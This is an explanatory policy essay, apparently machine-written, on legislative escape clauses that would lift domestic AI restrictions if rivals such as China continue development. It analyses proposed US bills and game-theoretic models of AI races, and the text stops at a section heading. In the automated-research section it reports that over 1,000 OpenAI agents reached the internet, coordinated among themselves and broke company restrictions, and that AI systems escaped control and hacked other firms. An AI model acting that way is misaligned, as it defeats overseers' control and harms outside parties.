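# Escape clauses that lift domestic AI restrictions when rival states continue development

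## What the clause does and which AI restrictions it would apply to

An escape clause is a provision that lifts or loosens a legal restriction if a named outside event occurs. Trade agreements, naval treaties and arms-control treaties have included such clauses, and some AI companies have written comparable terms about competitors into their own safety policies. In AI law, the clause would belong to a law that limits advanced AI development at home even though no other state has agreed to do the same. It would end that limit if a rival state named in the clause continued development. In American politics, the rival nearly always means China.

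Such a clause responds to a serious worry that a country that stops alone may lose a military or economic advantage to one that does not. A legislator who supports a restriction may still want to limit that loss, and an escape clause is a way to do so. But the clause also makes the restriction depend on what the rival does and on the judgment of whoever reports it. A law meant to protect the public from a dangerous technology could end up only as strict as the rules of the least cautious government.

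### The parts of the clause

A minimal version might read as follows:

> (a) If the Secretary finds, on clear and convincing evidence, that a listed foreign state is carrying out AI research that section 3 prohibits in the United States, the Secretary must publish the finding and report it to Congress. (b) Sixty days after publication, developers licensed under section 5 may carry out research of the same kind and scale as the finding describes. (c) The permission in (b) ends after 180 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. It ends immediately if the Secretary finds that the foreign state has stopped.

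The trigger is the event that activates the clause. In this specimen, it is research abroad of a kind that the law forbids at home. A drafter could instead choose a trigger such as a foreign model that passes a set test, or a shrinking lead (the distance between the two countries' best AI systems, usually given in months). The finding is the official determination that the trigger has occurred, and the specimen sets a demanding standard of proof for it. A lower standard would produce more false alarms, in which officials find that the rival has met the trigger when it has not, while a higher one would delay the response to a real advance.

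Paragraph (a) gives the decision to a single cabinet secretary, though a drafter could instead give it to the president or require a vote in Congress. Under "shall", a secretary who has made the finding must publish it, and the later steps then follow on a set schedule. If the drafter used "may" instead, the secretary could hold the finding back for diplomatic reasons or publish it when it suits the administration.

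Release is the loosening of the restriction that follows a finding. In the specimen, it covers only licensed developers doing work similar to the work abroad; a less targeted clause would void the whole statute. The sixty days give Congress time to object and the rival time to explain itself or stop. Paragraph (c) determines whether the restriction returns. Without it, a single finding, even a mistaken one, would end the restriction permanently.

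A legislature can always repeal a law it regrets, but the clause moves the decision to an earlier date and gives it to someone else. Repeal in the United States takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers without it. Under the specimen clause, one official with supporting evidence could get much of the same result in two months.

### When the danger has passed, and when others have not stopped

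A provision is an escape clause, in the sense used above, only if it lifts a restriction that officials consider too burdensome because rival states have not stopped development. This is easy to confuse with lifting a restriction when officials conclude that the danger has passed, either because safeguards now work or because a competent regulator now exists.

To decide whether the danger has passed, officials examine the restricted AI systems, but to decide whether a rival has stopped development, they need evidence from abroad. If the rival has continued, they can lift the restrictions even when the domestic systems are as dangerous as they were when the legislature restricted them. Defending that decision requires arguing that falling behind would be worse than accepting the danger. This may be true in a given case, but safety tests of domestic models can't establish it. If a statute let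 an official lift restrictions on either ground without saying which, the decision would be hard to check afterwards.

### Automated AI research

The question of an escape clause arises most directly for a limit on automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Researchers propose a change to a model or its training, write the code, test it at small scale, read the results and decide what to build at full scale. AI systems can take over one or more of these stages. If the resulting model is better at the same work, the next round goes faster, and the round after that faster still.

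Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, says the bill he co-authored to ban AI superintelligence targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. A researcher who asks a model to write the code for one experiment is automating far less, and a drafter has to decide where between these two cases the prohibition starts. That decision would also affect any escape clause, since officials would have to look for the same activity abroad.

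One reason to consider limiting a loop of this kind is that it could move faster than regulators can write rules. Another is that the work happens inside the company, before any product reaches a customer, so a law that governs only the release of models would not cover it.

The bill's sponsors mostly cite evidence about supervision. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders dated 3 September 2026, describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the restrictions the company had placed on them. The breach came to light in July, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. According to the same release, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged cases in which their AI systems escaped control and hacked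 into other companies' systems. These incidents don't involve AI designing its own successor, so their link to automated AI research is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a company that needs two weeks to notice what its agents are doing would probably struggle to check the code that such agents write for the next model. The sponsors also assert that models can already automate research to build smarter AI, but the press release that announced the bill's introduction includes no measurement to support this.

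### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sen. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. No person or company could develop or deploy such a system. A person who violated or tried to evade the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and a company would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

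The proposal pairs this permanent ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI development, which would last until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and obtain its approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

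The one-page summary has no separate line on automated AI research, but Casar's statement in the press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, lists "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans" among the capabilities that the bill would halt immediately. Roll Call also reports a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions.

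In the summary, the pause ends on purely domestic conditions: the regulator must exist and have rules. Foreign development appears only as something for the United States to prevent through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. Sanders and Casar list no condition under which continued development abroad would loosen the limits at home. A one-page summary can omit a waiver contained in the full bill, so this is evidence of the design the sponsors chose to present, not of every provision.

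The effect of an escape clause in this bill would depend on whether it applied to the pause or to the permanent ban. A clause on the pause would let companies resume advanced development before the regulator was ready. If the clause applied to the permanent ban, it would allow systems that the sponsors regard as a threat to humanity, because another government was also building them. People who supported an escape clause for the pause might well oppose one for the ban.

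An earlier Sanders proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), takes the opposite approach to an escape clause. Introduced in March, it would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes a safety law, and it would bar exports of advanced chips to countries that lack protective laws of their own. Another country's failure to regulate would not lift the U.S. moratorium.

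### The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a more moderate bill, shows how Congress might draft provisions for findings and deadlines. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records it as H.R. 9925, referred on 23 July to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a particular model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but the bill contains no general pause.

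The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving help with certain weapons beyond what is publicly available, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, or evading the control of its developer or user.

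Section 8 covers automated AI research because the power extends to internal use. The Secretary could restrict a model for particular purposes only, and could in principle stop a company from using it to build the next model while customers kept using it for other work. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would also cover any later model the company trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. Without that rule, a company could comply with the order and still transfer most of the restricted model's abilities to a successor.

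| Part | Specimen escape clause | Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Loosens a standing restriction | Imposes a temporary one |
| Trigger | Conduct of a foreign state | Risk from a particular model |
| Finding | Clear and convincing evidence, published | Written factual basis and reasons, published with redactions |
| Decision-maker | A cabinet secretary | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting an under secretary |
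| Extent | Licensed developers, matching research | All or part of development, deployment or internal use |
| Duration | 180 days | 45 days at most for a provisional order, 90 for a final one |
| If nobody acts | The restriction returns | The restriction ends |

The last row matters most in practice. To keep a final order in effect past 90 days, the Secretary must make a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must also rescind an order, in whole or in part, once its stated criteria are met or once the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without the order. A developer can apply for rescission and is entitled to an answer within 14 days. These grounds all concern the model, and none of the criteria for issuing, renewing or rescinding an order refers to a rival.

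Even so, an administration that wanted to keep pace with China could reach a similar result without an escape clause. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" issue or renew an order but has no duty to do either, so a Secretary who feared losing ground could let an order lapse on day 90. The bill would require a notice to congressional committees within seven days, stating that the order had lapsed and on what basis, but it would not require the Secretary to publish that explanation. An escape clause like the specimen would require a published finding about the rival. A written clause is therefore a loophole if the alternative is a firm statutory ban, but it might constrain the Secretary more than broad discretion would.

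Officials could copy the procedure in section 8 into an escape clause almost word for word, but they would have far weaker evidence about a foreign laboratory than about a domestic one. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that each of the largest developers would have to retain a licensed independent verifier with access to its unredacted records at any time. A verifier that judged a model to pose an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. No American verifier has this kind of access to a Chinese company.

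Another House bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The department would consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, though this bill also addresses dangers at home.

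### The race objection

President Trump opposes limits on AI on competitive grounds. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, Roll Call reported. In the same speech, according to Common Dreams, he promised to encourage the technology and "not rein it in". Because he opposes the restriction itself, he was not asking for an escape clause. But a legislator who wants a limit and needs votes from people who share Trump's view can offer to drop the limit if China does not slow down.

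If the American lead in AI is as large as Trump believes, a short pause would shrink it only slightly, so there is only a weak case for lifting restrictions at the first sign of rival development.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause unless an international agreement accompanies it. He answered that leaving companies to make voluntary commitments, based on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good reply to people who think companies should set their own limits, but it does not address those who accept binding rules and fear that a foreign competitor will ignore them. The sponsors address that fear in the international part of the bill, through agreements and export controls. Both take time to work, while the pause would start at once.

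The weight of the objection depends on why someone wants the restriction. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the bill and was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). On that view, a system that escapes its builders' control is dangerous whoever builds it, and lifting the restriction in response to China would add a second source of the same danger. Someone who mainly fears what a hostile government would do with a superior system has more reason to want the clause. Casar's warning about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI" covers both fears, so his opponents could cite the part about "the wrong humans" to argue for the clause.

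Others in the debate would rather solve the problem with a treaty. Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban. He had earlier urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal. Under such a deal, an American limit would no longer be unilateral, and a withdrawal clause in the treaty could serve the same purpose as an escape clause in the statute.

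### Congress after the election, and the talks with China

When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Republicans controlled Congress and it had little chance of passing. The sponsors said it should be a top priority for Democrats if they won both chambers in November, which they did. Scripps News' *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory* reported that the party had won at least 228 House seats and 54 Senate seats as of the day after the vote, with several races still open. The new Congress convenes in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so the sponsors of all these proposals would have to reintroduce them.

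Their majority does not let Democrats pass AI laws on their own, because Trump can veto them. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us." Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. On the early count, a bill backed by every Democrat would still need about 60 more votes in the House and about a dozen more in the Senate. It is also unclear whether AI will be the party's first priority. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker, named the cost of living and bipartisan cooperation as its focus.

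Any restriction that becomes law before 2029 probably needs either Trump's signature or a large bloc of Republican votes, and Trump and congressional Republicans are the people most likely to ask what happens if China carries on. That makes an escape clause more likely to appear in a serious bill, though this is a guess about bargaining. The restriction's supporters give up little by accepting the clause at the time of the vote, but they lose the restriction if an official later finds that a rival state has continued development.

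Talks with China have so far done little to change the question. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced in September a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also covered an agreement on a channel for AI incidents. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he described a direct line for either side to promptly warn the other of serious incidents, and a planned exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before their release. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he said he expected the two sides to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet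 Xi for the third time that year, and warned against illusions about their differences.

Bessent announced no limit on what either country may build, so an American restriction adopted on these terms would still be unilateral, and Chinese officials would break no promise by continuing frontier development. The incident line would be of little use to an escape clause, because an accident warning would reveal little about how far a research program has advanced. The exchange on testing may be more useful, because if American and Chinese officials measured models the same way, a drafter could write a trigger that both governments would interpret alike.

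## How the clause changes each state's incentives

If Congress restricted automated AI research without a matching Chinese commitment, China's leaders would decide whether to continue their own based partly on what they expected the United States to do next. With an escape clause, they would know that the US restrictions would be lifted if China continued.

The case for the clause is that it gives a rival less reason to continue development. Under an unconditional restriction, the law stops the rival's strongest competitor, so a rival that continues may build a lasting lead. Under an escape clause, the competitor resumes development if the rival continues. The rival then loses much of the advantage it would have gained, and faces the danger from a second unrestricted programme as well as its own. Supporters can add a domestic argument that legislators who would never vote to stop while China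 continues might vote to stop for as long as China also stops.

The hostage objection to the clause is that it lets a foreign government end the domestic restrictions, so whichever watched government worries least about safety decides how much safety everyone gets. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see the same danger in AI development generally, where the least cautious actor may determine the outcome.

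Either side can be right, depending on how dangerous the research is and on what each government believes about it.

### A worked illustration

The figures below are hypothetical. One state has restricted automated AI research, and a single rival must decide whether to continue. Assume that:

- a catastrophe costs every state 100;
- a lasting lead for the rival costs the restrained state 40 and gains the rival 40;
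- a rival that continues has a 50% chance of such a lead if the restrained state holds back, and a 10% chance if it releases;
- each unrestricted programme causes a catastrophe with probability c, independently of the other;
- if both states hold back, each scores zero.

If the rival continues, release reduces the rival's chance of a lasting lead by 40 percentage points, which is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 to the restrained state. But release also adds a second dangerous programme, which raises the probability of catastrophe from c to 1 − (1 − c)², or 2c − c². This increase of c(1 − c) carries an expected loss of c(1 − c) × 100, so release benefits the restrained state only if that loss is less than 16.

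At c = 0.10 the added risk costs 9. The restrained state would gain by releasing, so the rival can expect it to.

| Outcome at c = 0.10 | Restrained state | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stops, restriction stays | 0 | 0 |
| Rival continues, restriction stays | −30 | +10 |
| Rival continues, restriction lifts | −23 | −15 |

With the clause, the rival's payoff from continuing falls from +10 to −15, while stopping earns it zero. A rival that accepts these numbers stops. The restrained state does far better when the rival stops than it would by lifting its own restrictions, which would only improve its payoff from −30 to −23. Most of the clause's value here therefore comes from deterring the rival.

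If both governments hold the same estimate of c, the clause deters the rival over a fairly wide range. A rival that expects to develop alone gains from continuing if c is below 0.20, but a rival that expects release gains only if c is below about 0.02. Between those values, the clause changes the rival's decision, and the threat is believable because the restrained state would gain from release throughout the range. Below 0.02, the rival continues anyway, and the restrained state lifts its restrictions because it estimates that the extra danger is small.

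### When the governments disagree about the danger

Suppose the restrained state believes c is 0.25 and the rival believes it is 0.01. The rival expects to score about +2 even after release, so it continues. By the restrained state's own estimate, release adds 18.75 of risk to avoid a loss of 16. If the statute requires that the official "shall" release, the state must make its own position worse.

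When a trigger is met, the two governments are likely to disagree widely about how dangerous the research is. A government that restricts its own industry probably thinks the research is very dangerous, and a rival that continues after seeing the restriction probably thinks it is fairly safe. The calculation that justified the clause when both governments estimated the risk at 0.10 may therefore no longer hold.

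Giving the official discretion solves that problem but creates another. Suppose the restrained state's estimate is still 0.25 but the rival's is 0.10. The rival would stop if it expected release, but it can work out that release would hurt the restrained state and that a secretary who "may" release would probably decide against it. The rival therefore has reason to doubt the threat and continue. Only a mandatory clause deters the rival here, because it requires release even if the restrained state would later prefer not to. A drafter who chooses "shall" is betting that the rival fears the technology enough to stop. If the rival continues anyway, the state must add to a danger it already considers too large.

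### What the numbers assume

In the illustration, a lost lead is less than half as bad as a catastrophe, but officials may weigh it more heavily. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. Since c(1 − c) can never exceed 0.25, the expected harm added by a second programme can never exceed 25. An official who rates the harm of a lost lead above 62.5 will therefore favour release at every level of danger, and the safety evidence will make no difference to that choice once the rival has continued.

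The assumption that c stays fixed is also doubtful, because two competing programmes may both take fewer safety precautions. If release raised c from 0.10 to 0.15 for each of them, the total probability of catastrophe would rise from 10% to almost 28%. This would add 17.75 to the expected loss, and release would no longer be worthwhile. However, if both programmes would fail for the same technical reason, the second adds less risk than the formula gives.

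Lifting the restrictions might also do less to contain the rival than the drop from 50% to 10% suggests. A follower can progress faster by learning from the leader's models, methods and published results, a practice called drafting. If the restrained state was ahead, its return to research would give the rival something to learn from again.

The clause deters a rival only if the rival expects the restriction to be lifted if it continues development and to stay in place if it stops. In the illustration, the rival stops because stopping earns it zero, but that payoff depends on the restriction staying in place. If Chinese officials expect Washington to find a pretext for lifting it, or to misjudge what they are doing, stopping is worth less to them. The illustration makes this risk look smaller than it may be because it gives the restrained state nothing to gain from taking the lead. A real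 government might want the lead, and its rival would know that.

Each state decides once, knowing everything the other has done. Research takes time, and a rival that has built a lead before the restrictions are lifted has less to lose.

### More states, and the unilateralist's curse

A statute could name several rivals or let any foreign programme trigger the clause. If the clause covers five states, each with an independent 10% chance per year of triggering it, the chance that none does so in the first year is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that at least one does is therefore 41% in the first year and 79% over three years. If the clause covered only one state, the chance would take five years to reach 41%.

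A long list also weakens deterrence. Each of the five states knows that, even if it stops, there is a 34% chance per year that one of the other four will trigger the release, so its own restraint does less to keep the restrictions in place.

If all five states had restrictions with escape clauses triggered by one another's development, one breach could end every restriction, and the world would go from one unrestricted programme to five. With c at 0.10, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 10% to 41%, by the same arithmetic.

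Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a group can go wrong in this way even if every member means well. In their model, N agents each estimate, with some random error, the value of an initiative that any one of them could carry out, and an agent goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful and each agent has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a true value of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has about a 16% chance of making the mistake, but the chance that at least one of four agents makes it is about 50%.

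The unilateralist's curse also has a "spoiler" version, in which an outcome needs everyone's cooperation and any single agent can prevent it, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council. An escape clause that responds to any one state makes restraint this kind of outcome. Restraint can then fail even if no state is reckless, because estimates of the danger vary and the state with the lowest estimate decides the outcome for all.

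The model fits imperfectly because its agents care only about the common good, while governments also want an advantage over each other. That self-interest would normally make a breach more likely than the curse alone would.

Of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues discuss, a vote among the agents able to act translates most directly into law. A clause could require that a majority of the watched states continue development before the restrictions are lifted. If each of five states had a 10% chance of continuing in a given year, this rule would cut the yearly chance of lifting the restrictions from 41% to just under 1%. Requiring two states would put it at about 8%. But the states are not equal. If China continues and four smaller programmes stop, a majority rule keeps the United States restrained against the one competitor the clause was meant for.

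Bostrom and colleagues consider a group of five nations in which four agree to abide by a vote and the fifth intends to go ahead regardless. They suggest that the four might fairly exclude the fifth, since it would influence the others without making the same sacrifice. An escape clause does roughly the opposite, because it lets the holdout's conduct decide whether the others keep their restrictions. The defence is that the holdout has already changed the situation and the four have to respond to that. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that people who broke with a group have sometimes been right, citing Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. A state that continues may be right that the others overestimate the danger. But in that case the others should lift their restrictions because of evidence about safety, which an escape clause does not require.

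### What the formal race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to expect that lifting the restrictions would make each programme more dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its safety level. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The term e measures enmity between teams. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

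When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, the probability of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ ≥ en. With μ and e both at 1, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Cutting e, the level of hostility, to 0.5 reduces the two-team probability to zero. The result supports the earlier worry about treating c as fixed, because teams in this model give up safety to win. It also suggests that lowering hostility can reduce the risk more than adjusting the terms on which a state rejoins the race.

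With the same two hostile teams, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once the teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is only slightly ahead or behind has a clearer reason to take risks. An escape clause that requires an official to publish a finding about a rival's progress would supply this kind of information, and so could increase the risk.

### Four regimes for two states

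*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. The preprint, by researchers at KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions, has not been peer-reviewed. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. Pausing is fully safe, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win has a value of 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. The choice also depends on the capability gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage (W, from 0 to 1) and uncertainty about the technology (σ).

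Each state has two thresholds for C. Above one, it would pause if its rival paused, and above the other, it would pause even if its rival raced. These thresholds produce four regimes. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race. In Trust, each state does best to match the other, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both find it rational to pause. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

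For two equally capable states, the preprint's formulas give these ranges for C:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Both race | Each matches the other | Each pauses regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

An escape clause best fits the middle column, where a state wants to pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races, as the clause provides. Announcing the clause in advance could help two wary governments settle on the pause. In the right-hand column, a state does better to stay restrained whatever its rival does, so using the clause would leave it worse off.

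Subversion resembles the situation of a leading country that restrains itself alone. Roussel and colleagues do not model a conditional law, but its effect can be calculated from their formulas. With a capability gap of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, the laggard scores 0.12 if both pause and 0.21 if it races alone, so it races. The leader then scores 0.51 if it stays paused and 0.45 if it races too, so the laggard can count on it to stay paused. Under a mandatory clause, the laggard would have to choose between mutual restraint, which scores 0.12, and a mutual race, which scores −0.20. It would pause, and the leader's score would rise from 0.51 to 0.88.

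This argument for a binding clause is stronger than the usual deterrence argument because it works even though the leader would not want to carry out the threat. But it depends on the laggard knowing C, the harm from a catastrophe, and agreeing with the leader about it. The preprint treats this harm as an objective fact and leaves differing beliefs to future work. It also models a single decision between two states, so it does not cover the problems of delay and of many rivals.

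Roussel and colleagues argue that governments may be moving towards conditions where restraint is rational, because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Their evidence of this rise is fairly good for researchers and the public but weaker for governments. The official steps they cite, such as the Bletchley Declaration and the creation of national AI safety institutes, date from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office and opposed limits for competitive reasons.

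### Threatening to race again

In practice, restraint would last for months or years, with each side watching the other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this with two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as that firm moves further above the threshold. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves so that capability rises no faster than the threshold.

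The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single measure of the disaster risk the firms would face if both raced. At a low hazard, pacing together cannot last, because either firm gains by racing. At a high hazard, the pacing strategy is stable but unconditional racing is not. In between, either pattern can persist.

One numerical example has a middle band from 0.5 to 1.0 and an effective hazard of 0.9. Two equal firms that start at the threshold would each earn 0.40 per unit of initial profit by pacing together and about 0.34 by racing together. But slowing down is worthwhile only if the other firm responds to it. A firm with a small lead that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once.

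Fudenberg and Koh then examine a strategy that closely resembles an escape clause: both firms pace, but if either races, both race forever after. If the risk is not too high, this strategy sustains permanent pacing exactly when each firm would rather pace together than race together. The threat is credible because, once one firm races, racing is the other's best reply. When the risk is high enough, carrying out the threat would go against a firm's own interest. Pacing can still survive at that level because each firm wants to avoid the disaster anyway. Similarly, in the worked illustration at c = 0.25, the restrained state would rather not carry out the release.

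A delay in seeing a rival's progress matters most in the middle band. A firm whose internal progress stays hidden for a fixed period can race during that time and keep its lead even after the rival responds. If the delay is too long, pacing breaks down. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by having outside evaluators work inside the company.

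That result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more information increases the danger, because the two models concern different uses of information. In the older model, teams learn how close the contest is before making a single choice, and nobody can respond to a breach. In the newer one, each firm sees what the other is doing and can respond. Drafters therefore have reason to base the trigger on whether the rival has resumed prohibited work rather than on how narrow the gap between the countries has become.

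Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to competition between the United States and China, but the players in their model maximise profit and lose only profit in a disaster. Pacing would be easier to sustain if the players also counted the harm to society. The model's punishment is also permanent, whereas a statute could lift restrictions for only 180 days. A temporary release would deter the rival less, but it would let the states return to restraint after a mistake or a change of government.

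### The deregulation critique and the pause that would never pass

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the reasoning that makes an escape clause attractive. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this belief rests on three false promises: that speed produces a lasting lead, that deregulation speeds up innovation, and that the result makes a nation safer. In his view, when each country acts on this belief, all of them become more vulnerable.

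Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If leads vanish that quickly, the loss from falling behind should be much smaller than the 40 assumed in the illustration. If it were 10, release would prevent a loss of only 4 and would be worthwhile only if c were below about 0.04. However, Abiri's figures predate 2026, and past convergence may be a poor guide to automated AI research, in which even a brief lead could compound.

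His claim that regulation does little to slow development is harder to apply to a ban on automated AI research. His evidence includes a pilot of a federal risk-management framework in which 67% of participants said it streamlined their processes, and a study that found a 15% increase in funding for financial technology firms in a supervised testing scheme. Both concern rules about how to do permitted work. A ban is meant to stop the work, so it will slow development if it succeeds.

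An escape clause is also narrower than the Regulation Sacrifice that Abiri describes, in which a country drops its safeguards in advance because a rival might get ahead. The clause keeps safeguards in place until an official finds that the rival has continued development. But after that finding, the clause can have the same result, with each government citing the other as its reason for having no restriction.

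In practice, the alternative to a conditional pause may be no pause at all. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Trump holds a similar view, and Democrats lack the votes to override his veto. If an unconditional bill has almost no chance of becoming law, there is no use in comparing its deterrent effect with that of a conditional law.

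The strength of this reply depends on how long the conditional law would last. If the clause has a 10% chance of lifting the restriction each year, the restriction has a 59% chance of surviving five years. If the only goal is to have a restriction in force at that point, the clause is worth accepting when it makes enactment at least 1.7 times as likely, for example by raising the chance from 10% to 17%. This calculation favors the unconditional law by treating it as permanent, although Congress could repeal it under the same foreign pressure.

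But the clause would itself affect the 10% yearly chance of release, because companies that wanted to resume research would have a reason to argue that China had met the trigger. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race comes from the technology industry, and they compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats. They doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a clause might go unused for years and do little harm. Yet they also warn that talk of a race could push China into one, and a statute that singles out China could add to that pressure. If lobbying and Chinese reactions raised the yearly chance of release to 25%, the restriction would have only a 24% chance of lasting five years, and the clause would have to more than quadruple the odds of enactment to be worth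 including.

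## What counts as a rival continuing

In the payoff illustration, the rival either stopped or continued, and both governments knew which. A statute has to define "continuing" in terms an official can check, and the definition largely determines how long the restriction lasts. A drafter could choose among four triggers, which would be met at very different times given the facts of late 2026.

| Trigger | What an official measures | When it would fire |
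|---|---|---|
| The rival has no similar restriction | The rival's laws | On the day the restriction starts |
| The rival passes a stated capability | Test results for the rival's best model | At once, in some months or not for years, depending on the level |
| The lead falls below a stated number of months | The gap between the two countries' best models | At once if the number is nine, not yet if it is three |
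| The rival's progress exceeds a stated rate | The rise in the rival's test results over a set period | At once if the limit is the leader's new, slower pace; a close call if it is the leader's old pace |

### A rival with no similar restriction

Under the simplest trigger, an official compares the two countries' laws and lifts the restriction if the rival has nothing similar. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reported in July that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down, and talks since then have produced no limit on development. If Congress passed a restriction with this trigger, the condition for lifting it would therefore already be met when it took effect, and the restriction would end immediately.

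A grace period would help because it would make the restriction an offer with a deadline. The statute could, for example, give the rival a year to adopt a matching law. But a rival with no interest in the offer could wait, and the restriction would end on a date known in advance.

The word "similar" is also open to dispute. Chinese models must already pass government safety and content reviews before release, though Hajdari notes that the rules don't cover changes made afterwards. A Chinese official could present those reviews as a restriction, but they govern what reaches the public, and automated AI research happens before that. Beijing could also pass a closely matching law and not enforce it, which would keep the American restriction in place while Chinese research continued. A US administration that wanted to end the restriction could treat every difference in wording as a failure to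 match. A drafter can make both tactics harder by listing what the foreign law must prohibit, at what scale, and which agency must enforce it.

### A stated capability

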